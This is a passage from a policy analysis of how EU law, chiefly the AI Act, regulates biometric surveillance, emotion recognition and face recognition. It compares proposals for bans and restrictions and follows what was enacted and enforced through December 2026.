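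A call centre might log its employees' keystrokes, film their faces and analyse their voices for irritation throughout every shift. The draft AI Act classed systems that monitor workers' performance as high risk, so the developer would have to meet technical standards, but the monitoring could continue. Wendehorst and Duller's proposed ban on comprehensive surveillance of people's work life would probably end it. If the company kept only the voice analysis, the system would more likely fall into the study's restricted tier as emotion recognition. Companies might therefore try to avoid the ban by removing one sensor at a time until their lawyers considered the rest acceptable.

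### The case for a ban

In the presentation where she argued against a ban, Wendehorst also called for an objective debate about risks and opportunities, the University of Vienna reports. Two months before the study appeared, the data protection authorities had called for a ban in a joint opinion, which they announced in *EDPB & EDPS call for ban on use of AI* (2021).

| Practice | April 2021 draft | Wendehorst and Duller | EDPB and EDPS |
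|---|---|---|---|
| Live face search by police in public places | Ban with three exceptions | Restricted | Ban |
| Face search by private companies in public places | High risk | Restricted | Ban |
| Sorting people by ethnicity or sex from their faces | Duty to inform | Restricted | Ban |
| Emotion recognition | Duty to inform; high risk in some police and border uses | Restricted; prohibited if it infringes mental privacy | Ban, except for purposes such as health and research |

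The EDPB and EDPS first object on grounds of proportionality. To find a few people in a railway station, a system has to process the faces of everyone there, and the operator has no good way to inform them all or let them exercise their rights. The authorities also fear that people who can no longer expect to be anonymous in public will be less willing to join protests or express opinions. Identifying demonstrators from a recording can deter them as much as identifying them live, so the draft's distinction between the two offers them little protection. They are also no better off if a private security firm runs the cameras instead of the police.

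Their most powerful argument is that, even under the conditions, the number of suspects will almost always be "high enough" to justify running the system continuously. A simple calculation supports this. If judges in one city authorise 500 week-long searches a year, each for one suspect, nine or ten searches are under way on an average day, so the police almost never switch the system off, even though every search is lawful. With only 50 searches a year, at random times, the system would still run on about six days in ten.

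The authorities were criticising the Commission's draft, but their argument applies equally to a restricted tier in which each search is assessed separately. Lawmakers could cap the total hours of scanning in each city. This would protect people's anonymity on most days, but everyone who walked past the cameras on the remaining days would still have their face scanned.

The best argument for restriction rather than a ban is that a ban broad enough to prevent mass surveillance also forbids harmless uses. The EDPB and EDPS want to forbid all "automated recognition of human features" by AI in places open to the public, "in any context". Taken literally, this would forbid someone sitting on a park bench to unlock their phone with their face. The authorities surely did not intend that, since their argument is about remote identification. But the ban might well cover glasses that tell a blind person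 which friend is approaching, because the glasses have to scan strangers' faces to find the friend's. To allow such uses, lawmakers would have to write conditions, as they would under a restriction. They would also have to do so for the authorities' own exceptions for emotion recognition in health and research.

A ban can also miss harmful practices. The bans in the joint opinion would not clearly cover the shopping centre, since a phone signal is not a human feature. They would stop the call centre from analysing voices for irritation, but the ban on recognising people applies only to publicly accessible spaces, so it would not cover the keystroke logging in a closed office. Wendehorst and Duller's proposals deal better with both cases because they also depend on how closely an operator follows people and what it concludes about them.

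Two studies for the Greens/EFA group in Parliament focused on public surveillance. *Biometric and behavioural mass surveillance in EU Member states*, by Ragazzi, Kuskonmaz and colleagues, warns that remote identification could become mass surveillance "if left unchecked", which is consistent with either strict conditions or a ban. Greens/EFA's *Impacts of the use of biometric and behavioural mass surveillance technologies* calls for a ban on biometric recognition, at least in publicly accessible places. It argues that governments have produced no evidence that the technology works well enough to justify its risks, and that thieves could steal biometric identifiers or authorities could use them for new purposes. The demand for evidence is reasonable, and a restricted tier could make it a condition. But the study presents the choice as one between a ban and a road to totalitarianism, which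 leaves out the option Wendehorst and Duller recommended.

Parliament's research service later published another study, by Gloria González Fuster and Michalina Nadolna Peeters, for Parliament's science and technology panel, STOA. According to the abstract in LSTS's *New study on biometrics & AI by STOA*, they found that EU law concentrates on the use of biometric data for identification and so leaves out many developments that seriously affect fundamental rights and democracy. Wendehorst and Duller's new definitions rest on similar reasoning, but González Fuster and Nadolna Peeters give more prominence to democracy, as do the data protection authorities. Their study also includes policy recommendations, as Digital Policy Alert notes. Either conditions or a ban would need definitions that reach beyond identification, so agreeing that the law had a gap did not settle which of the two should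 fill it.

### Whether conditions hold once the cameras are in place

The history of the EU's own databases gives some reason to doubt that conditions on the use of biometrics last. Greens/EFA's study describes how the EU introduced biometrics in visas, passports and identity cards as part of its border policies, then extended their purpose to the internal security of member states. People who had given their fingerprints for a visa could not take them back when the purpose changed.

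A ban would make face recognition harder to expand than a system of conditions would. Lawmakers could still repeal the ban, just as they could loosen conditions, and police could later add face recognition to the ordinary cameras most cities already have. But without legal uses, a city has no reason to buy matching software, train staff or compile a watch list, so starting a programme would require a visible political decision and new spending. Adding an offence to an existing list of permitted searches requires much less. Violations of a ban would also be easier to recognise, because any face search of a crowd would be illegal. With conditions, an outsider would have to find out whether a judge approved the search and whether the police kept to the terms.

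These considerations most strongly support a ban on searching crowds by face. They give much less reason to ban a hospital from identifying an unconscious patient by face, because staff compare one person with a set of records and nobody else has to pass in front of the camera.

*A limited ban on biometric surveillance undermines its own potential* (2022), by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, warns that banning only live identification could encourage police and other camera operators to store more footage for later analysis. Wendehorst and Duller's restricted tier would cover both live identification and searches of recordings, but it deals with live identification separately from other biometric identification. If the conditions for searching recordings were looser, police could still avoid the stricter conditions on live identification by searching the footage later.

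## What became of the proposals, from Parliament's amendments to December 2026

Wendehorst and Duller's category of biometrics-based data came close to becoming law. In 2022 a group of digital rights organisations asked lawmakers, in Access Now's *Prohibit remote biometric categorisation in publicly accessible spaces*, to define the same term. They argued that under the draft's narrow definition, a company that inferred people's sex from the smell of their sweat, or grouped them by skin colour, could claim that the Act did not apply.

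The group gave its wording in a fuller version of the paper, Access Now's *Prohibit biometric categorisation in publicly accessible spaces, and any discriminatory biometric categorisation*. It would define biometrics-based data as data resulting from technical processing of bodily or behavioural signals that "may or may not allow or confirm the unique identification" of a person. Neither paper mentions Wendehorst and Duller, so the shared term does not show that the study influenced the campaign.

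Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The position defined "biometric-based data" in terms very close to the campaigners' wording, and gave facial expressions, pulse, voice, keystrokes and gait as examples. Parliament also widened the definition of emotion recognition to cover thoughts and states of mind.

In the final Act, adopted in 2024, negotiators changed the definition of biometric data instead of adding the new term. Article 3(34), which appears in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, keeps the GDPR's definition except for the condition that the data allow or confirm unique identification. A camera that infers a known customer's mood from her face now clearly uses biometric data, even if the software could not identify her from it.

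The new definition still covers only personal data, so the dispute over audience-measuring systems that supposedly process none continues. An explanatory recital of the Act, reprinted in DATUREX's *Recital 14*, also states that biometric data "should be interpreted in light of" the GDPR's definition. A company could argue that this brings back the identification requirement. The argument looks weak, because a recital cannot override an article and the same recital mentions categorisation and emotion recognition as uses of biometric data.

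### Parliament's bans and the compromise of December 2023

Parliament's position resembled the study's on definitions but not on bans. Wendehorst and Duller had wanted to allow live remote identification under conditions, whereas Parliament voted to ban it in public places for everyone, without exceptions. Parliament would have let police search recordings only with a judge's authorisation and only in connection with a serious crime that had already happened. It also voted to ban most categorisation by sensitive traits, as well as emotion recognition in policing, border management, workplaces and education.

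The campaigners had wanted to go further and ban all biometric categorisation in public places, workplaces and schools. They also wanted to ban inferring any of 13 listed attributes, including sex, disability, and language or dialect, in any setting. The technology trade association CCIA Europe objected that the longer lists of prohibited and high-risk systems would burden or even outlaw useful applications.

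National governments wanted to keep live identification available to the police. After three days of talks in December 2023, negotiators agreed on a text that departed from Parliament's full ban, as Biometric Update's *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU* reports.

### Police searches, live and recorded

Article 5(1)(h) of the final Act forbids police to use live remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions similar to those in the 2021 draft. The exception for finding suspects is narrower than in the draft. It covers 16 types of serious crime, such as murder, rape and armed robbery, and applies only if the maximum sentence is at least four years. The draft had a longer list of offences and a three-year threshold.

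The conditions are stricter too. Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted person, which makes it harder to obtain one authorisation for a whole category of people. They must first assess the effect on fundamental rights. In an emergency they can still start without a judge's approval, but they must request it within 24 hours, and if the judge refuses, they must stop and delete the data. National authorities report the number of authorisation decisions each year, and the Commission publishes aggregated figures. These figures answer the complaint that, under the draft, outsiders could not have found out how widely states used its exceptions. Reporting does not limit the number of authorisations, so a large city could still have a search under way on most days.

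Police face fewer restrictions when they search recordings than when they identify people live. The Act classes systems for searching recordings as high risk, and Article 26(10) requires authorisation within 48 hours when police look for a particular suspect or convicted person. They don't need it for the "initial identification" of a potential suspect based on facts linked to the offence. For example, if a camera films an unknown man throwing a flare in a stadium, police can run his face against a database the next day without asking a judge. If they identify him and then want to trace him through footage from the city's railway stations, they need authorisation. The second search scans the faces of many more bystanders, which may justify the difference, but a false match in the first search can bring an innocent person into the investigation.

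The boundary between live and recorded searches is therefore important. Under the Act's recitals, "minor delays" do not exempt a search from the ban, and a search counts as retrospective only after a significant delay. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices suggest that a delay is significant at least once the person has probably left the place where they were filmed. By that standard, police could wait until a demonstration had dispersed and then identify the participants under the looser rules for recorded searches.

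The ban still does not cover private companies. A football club that scans its supporters must comply with the GDPR and, in future, the rules for high-risk systems, but the Act does not list the purposes for which the club may search. This is the largest gap between the final text and the study's restricted tier, which covered live identification for law enforcement "and other purposes".

But the club would face a stricter rule than the police on checking matches. Article 14(5), as consolidated in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires two competent people to confirm an identification separately before anyone acts on it. The 2021 draft had applied this check to all remote identification. The final Act lets EU or national law waive it in policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. Police still may not take a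 decision that adversely affects someone's legal position based on the match alone, but one officer's confirmation could be enough. This exemption is misplaced, because a second independent check is most valuable where a mistake can lead to an arrest.

### Emotion recognition and sensitive traits

Article 5(1)(f) bans systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere, emotion recognition is classed as high-risk, including at borders and in police stations, where Parliament had also wanted to ban it.

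The scope of the ban depends on what counts as an emotion and what counts as biometric data. The recitals list happiness, anger and shame among the emotions but exclude physical states such as pain and fatigue. A haulage company may therefore use a camera to detect when a driver is falling asleep. Detecting an obvious smile or a raised voice is also allowed, as long as nobody uses it to infer what the person feels.

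The Commission's guidelines, which do not bind courts, apply these distinctions to less obvious cases.

| System | Position under the emotion recognition ban |
|---|---|
| Infers an employee's stress from typing rhythm | Banned: the way someone types is biometric data |
| Infers an employee's mood from the wording of emails | Not covered: the text is not biometric data |
| Detects anger in the voices of call centre staff | Banned |
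| Detects anger in the voices of the call centre's customers | Not covered |
| Looks for signs of burnout or depression at work | Banned: the medical exception is narrower than this |
| Assesses a job applicant's emotions in a video interview | Banned: recruitment counts as part of the workplace |

The first two rows show the problem that Wendehorst and Duller raised with their example of wrinkles and shopping records. The AI Act bans employers from analysing employees' typing rhythm to find out who is unhappy, but not from analysing what they type, because the ban covers only inferences from biometric data. The conclusion and its consequences for the employee could be identical, and the text may well reveal more. Data protection and employment law still limit such monitoring.

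The distinction between staff and customers is easier to defend. An employee cannot easily leave a job to avoid a microphone, and her employer decides whether to promote or dismiss her. A customer usually has less at stake, but not when she is calling her bank about a missed mortgage payment.

Article 5(1)(g) bans biometric categorisation that infers race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The list omits sex, age and disability. The ban exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric data, which developers may need to do when checking whether their software works equally well for different groups. Software that is a minor and technically necessary part of another service, such as a filter that alters faces on a social network, does not count as categorisation.

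Article 5(1)(b) matters more for the company that sells overpriced investments to people over 70. It bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or poverty in ways likely to cause significant harm, whether the company finds its customers through a camera or through purchases of hearing-aid batteries. The 2021 draft contained a narrower version limited to physical or psychological harm, while the final recitals also mention financial interests. The ban follows the study's reasoning better than any rule specifically about biometrics, although the victims would have to show that the harm was significant.

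### The recommendations and their outcomes

Lawmakers adopted the substance of several recommendations in a weaker or narrower form and rejected others.

| Recommendation | Outcome by December 2026 | Article of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Base definitions on biometrics-based data | Term dropped, but biometric data no longer has to identify anyone | 3(34) |
| Define biometric inferences and perhaps limit them | No definition; ban on inferring some sensitive traits from biometric data | 5(1)(g) |
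| Ban comprehensive surveillance of private or work life | Not adopted | None |
| Ban infringements of mental privacy and integrity | No general ban; emotion recognition banned at work and in education | 5(1)(f) |
| Create a tier of restricted practices | No separate tier; conditions on police identification | 5(1)(h), 5(2)–(7), 26(10) |
| Regulate decisions based on biometric techniques | Two-person check with exemptions; right to an explanation | 14(5), 86 |
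| Let the Commission update the prohibited list | Yearly review, but changes require legislation | 112(1) |
| Provide for automated consent management | Absent from the Act; related proposal in a separate bill | None |

Without a ban on comprehensive surveillance, the call centre that films its staff, logs their keystrokes and analyses their voices could continue everything except analysing voices for irritation. It would have to comply with data protection and employment law and, later, with the high-risk rules on monitoring workers.

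The Act does little about reading brain signals. Its recitals mention "machine-brain interfaces" as a possible means of manipulation, and Article 5(1)(a) prohibits manipulation that distorts people's behaviour and causes significant harm. A headset that only records what its wearer is thinking about does not manipulate anyone, so this prohibition would not cover it. If an employer used the headset to infer workers' emotions, the ban on emotion recognition in the workplace would probably apply, but a games company could use it to infer its customers' emotions.

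Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system seriously affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but not the relative weight of each factor, which Wendehorst had recommended disclosing in her consumer study. A rejected applicant might learn that software scored her voice but not how much the score counted.

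Automated consent management has made the least progress. In November 2025 the Commission proposed machine-readable consent signals as part of its "digital omnibus", a package to simplify EU digital law. A browser could send a person's choice to each website automatically, so that they would not have to answer every consent banner. The part of the package that became law in July 2026 amends only the AI Act and the rules on aviation and machinery, so it does not introduce these signals. Even if lawmakers adopt them, the signals would do only part of what Wendehorst and Duller proposed, because they would not transmit requests to erase data already collected, such as pulse readings held by a research laboratory.

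### The delay to the high-risk rules

The rules for high-risk biometric systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards were late and many member states had not set up the necessary authorities. The delay covers remote identification, categorisation by sensitive traits and emotion recognition.

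The delay applies to the two-person check and the authorisation requirement for searches of recordings as well as to developers' paperwork, because they all belong to the same chapter. Systems already on the market by December 2027 stay outside the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly, and developers can keep selling units of the same model. For systems intended for public authorities, the final deadline is 2 August 2030. A police force that buys face recognition software in 2027 may therefore have until then to comply, nine years after the study appeared.

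The AI Act's transparency duties, including the duty to inform people about emotion recognition and categorisation, kept their original date of 2 August 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. A shop that analyses its customers' moods in December 2026 therefore has the same main obligation under the Act as in the 2021 draft, which is to tell them. The GDPR still applies, but the additional protection that negotiators agreed on in 2023 does not.

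### Early enforcement

The bans on emotion recognition, categorisation and live police searches have applied since 2 February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them took effect only on 2 August 2026. Companies that breach the bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, according to *Chapter II*, an online guide to the Act's prohibitions. In May 2026 member states were still designating the authorities that would impose these fines.

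Hungary provided an early test of the police rules. In March 2025 its parliament banned Pride marches and allowed police to identify participants by face recognition. Digital rights groups argued that this violated the AI Act. Attending a banned march is not among the three exceptions, so a live search would be illegal. The Act's ban on live searches does not cover comparing photographs afterwards, though that would probably still deter people from marching. The Act separately prohibits untargeted searches of recordings, but that rule has been postponed to December 2027.

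Regulators have meanwhile relied more on data protection law than on the AI Act. In November 2025 Spain's data protection authority fined the airport operator Aena about €10 million under the GDPR for using face recognition at boarding without adequately assessing the risks. Passengers had volunteered for the system. The case shows that regulators can act against private operators without the AI Act, at least where a company has enrolled people by name and its procedures are open to inspection.

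### Changing the prohibited list by legislation

Wendehorst and Duller wanted the Commission to update the list of prohibited practices itself, because new legislation might be too slow. Article 112 of the final Act only requires the Commission to review the list every year and report to Parliament and the Council. The Commission can propose a change, but legislators have to adopt it.

The first review appeared on 20 May 2026 as the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). Commission staff had examined 3,791 reported AI incidents from January 2024 to May 2025, drawn mostly from media coverage around the world. They found that no prohibition covered systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The bans on manipulation did not apply because these systems do not manipulate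 the victims into doing anything.

Legislators were already amending the Act when the review came out. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June (European Parliament, 2026), and the amendment became law in July. The two new bans took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* credits Michael McNamara, the Irish member who steered the bill through Parliament.

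The bans cover systems intended to produce such material, as well as general image generators if this is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the developer has not taken reasonable precautions. Users break the rule only if they use a system for that purpose. These systems are not biometric techniques in the study's sense, since they create a false picture of a body and do not have to identify or assess anyone, but the bans are a test of whether legislation can keep up with a new harm.

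Legislation brought in the ban almost as quickly as the Commission could have. Where the Act lets the Commission change a list itself, Parliament and the Council have three months to object and can extend that by another three. If the Commission had used such a power on the day of its review, a ban could have taken effect between 20 August and 20 November. Legislation took until 2 December, including a deliberate transition period for companies. The Commission might have acted sooner if it had held the power, since even the latest incidents it examined were almost a year old. However, legislation let elected legislators decide how far to restrict software that produces images, video and audio, including exceptions for consent, medicine and criminal investigations.

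This case was unusually favourable, however, because a bill to amend the Act was already before Parliament and hardly anyone defends software that creates fake nude images of people without their consent. Banning a new brain-reading headset could take years if it had a profitable market and no bill was under way.

Emotion recognition at borders is a harder case, and the power to update the list would not have helped. Slightly more than 10 per cent of the 547 responses to a consultation in summer 2025 proposed new prohibitions, and many of those on biometrics asked for a wider ban on emotion recognition. The Commission counted respondents who skipped the question as satisfied with the list, so the figure may understate support. It saw no immediate need for a wider ban, citing a lack of evidence that the high-risk rules were insufficient, but marked the subject for further consideration. Such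 evidence could not yet exist because the high-risk rules had not started to apply, and since their postponement it cannot exist before December 2027.
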